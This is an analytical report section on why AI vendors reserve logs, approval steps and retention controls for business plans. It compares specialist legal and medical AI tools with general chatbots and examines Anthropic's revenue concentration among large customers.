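A vendor may reserve a feature for higher plans even if it costs little to run. If 1,000 companies each paid an extra $10,000 a year for a higher plan because of its logs, giving the logs to everyone would put $10 million a year at risk, however little the storage cost. Logs suit a higher plan because large organisations need them and most individuals don't. Source links, by contrast, make the free product more useful, and removing them would give people a reason to switch to a rival.

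### Specialist tools and the chatbots that others use

Lawyers who can afford a specialist product get more help with checking than a general chatbot offers by default. Thomson Reuters (2026) says that lawyers using CoCounsel Legal can watch the agent reason, redirect it and challenge its assumptions, and that the finished work cites Westlaw sources. Clio's *OpenAI’s Usage Policies Update and the Case for Legal-Specific AI* contrasts tools that look up real cases and current statutes with general tools not designed for legal work. Both companies sell legal products, and neither claim shows how often users catch errors.

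The underlying model may be the same in both kinds of product. In Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to law firms, both commented on using OpenAI's general model. A specialist vendor mainly adds a legal database, checks against it and a workflow suited to lawyers. A web link can show a tenant that a case exists, but it may lead to a blog post that misdescribes the case, and an ordinary web search won't reliably show whether a higher court has reversed the decision.

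The gap is narrowing because specialist databases are becoming available inside general chatbots. LawSites' *Descrybe brings verified legal research to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the legal research company Descrybe made its research engine available inside ChatGPT in July 2026. The engine has more than 300 million records, including court decisions, statutes and information on how later courts treated a case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help collection also lists Astra for Law, which offers legal research but has its own access requirements.

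These additions could help a solo lawyer who can't afford Westlaw. They will do less for people who represent themselves, the largest group in Charlotin's database of false citations, because those people won't look for a checking tool unless they know a citation needs checking. A lookup that ran automatically whenever ChatGPT cited a case would reach them too.

Privacy law generally requires a vendor to sign a business associate agreement, a contract to protect patient data, before handling that data for a US clinic. Self-service ChatGPT Business doesn't include one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*, so a clinic needs a plan negotiated with OpenAI. Anthropic offers the agreement to eligible Enterprise customers, including those who buy online, but a practice with three doctors would have to pay for 20 seats, 17 of them unused.

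OpenAI also has a plugin that connects ChatGPT to patient charts in Epic, a widely used hospital records system, once an administrator has configured it. Doctors can then check an answer against the chart. A specialist scribe such as Abridge goes further by linking a sentence in the note to the part of the conversation that supports it. Patients who describe their symptoms to the free version of ChatGPT get web links at best, and those links can't show whether the advice fits their medical history.

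### Anthropic's revenue from large customers

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from large accounts, according to Sacra's summary of the company's amended securities filing of 2 November 2026. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the other 26%.

Those figures work out at roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one, so Anthropic would have to lose about 9,500 average small customers to match the loss of one average large one. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the top five customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of about $1.7 billion each, which gives a vendor a strong reason to consider their feature requests.

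The 74% is not quite the business share of revenue, because many small businesses fall below $100,000. Anthropic's share is also a poor guide to the whole industry. OpenAI probably depends more on consumers, since ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by August.

Some large customers also resell the model. Vercel, for example, uses Claude internally and offers it to developers through its own platform, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. A reseller may care most about price and speed, and it can decide which approval steps to show its users. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some customers who buy there may rely on the cloud company for logs and access controls.

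### What buyers use their bargaining power for

Demand for lower prices shows up most clearly in the accounts. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Competition probably explains much of that, and the filing doesn't separate the discounts buyers negotiated from price cuts available to everyone. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the chief executive of one technology company described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as existential.

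No comparable evidence shows what buyers gave up for review features. A customer that spends $2 million a year might insist on better audit logs, or it might accept the standard ones and use all its influence to get a 10% discount, worth $200,000. The size of the account doesn't show which it chose.

Buyers may also want to keep fewer records. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for a weaker third quarter. This is a brief remark about one model, but it is consistent with interest among law firms and others in zero data retention. Custom retention settings can serve both buyers that want to delete conversations quickly and those that must keep them for years.

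Anthropic's pricing gives it a reason to favour some review features over others. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%. Anthropic earns no usage fees while an agent waits overnight for approval, but it keeps earning them if the agent writes a log as it works instead. Approval steps could still increase Anthropic's revenue if they made a cautious bank willing to give agents work it would otherwise withhold.

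### Safeguards for everyone or control over staff

The hopeful interpretation is that business customers pay for the development of safeguards, which vendors can then offer to everyone at little extra cost. Auto mode fits this interpretation best. Codex's exportable logs may fit it too, though developers could have wanted them for their own debugging. Source links and ChatGPT's approval prompts fit less well, because they are also useful to individuals and might exist without any business customers.

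On the other reading, businesses are buying control over their own staff and records. ChatGPT's locked chats, for example, have let Enterprise and Edu users hide selected conversations behind a PIN since October 2026, but the employer's authorised staff can still read them through the compliance export. That access is reasonable for a company that may have to produce evidence in court, but it does not help the employee decide whether the AI's answer is right.

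For the most expensive features, the plans on sale fit the second reading better. Logs, exports, retention settings and role-based controls help an organisation supervise people or reconstruct events. An individual has no staff to supervise and can already see in the chat history what they asked and what the AI replied, so most of these features would add little. The main exception is when an individual uses an agent that acts through other apps. Someone whose agent has sent 30 emails and moved 200 files could use a plain list of those actions with a way to undo them, but companies that buy logs for auditors have little reason to ask for one that the public could understand.
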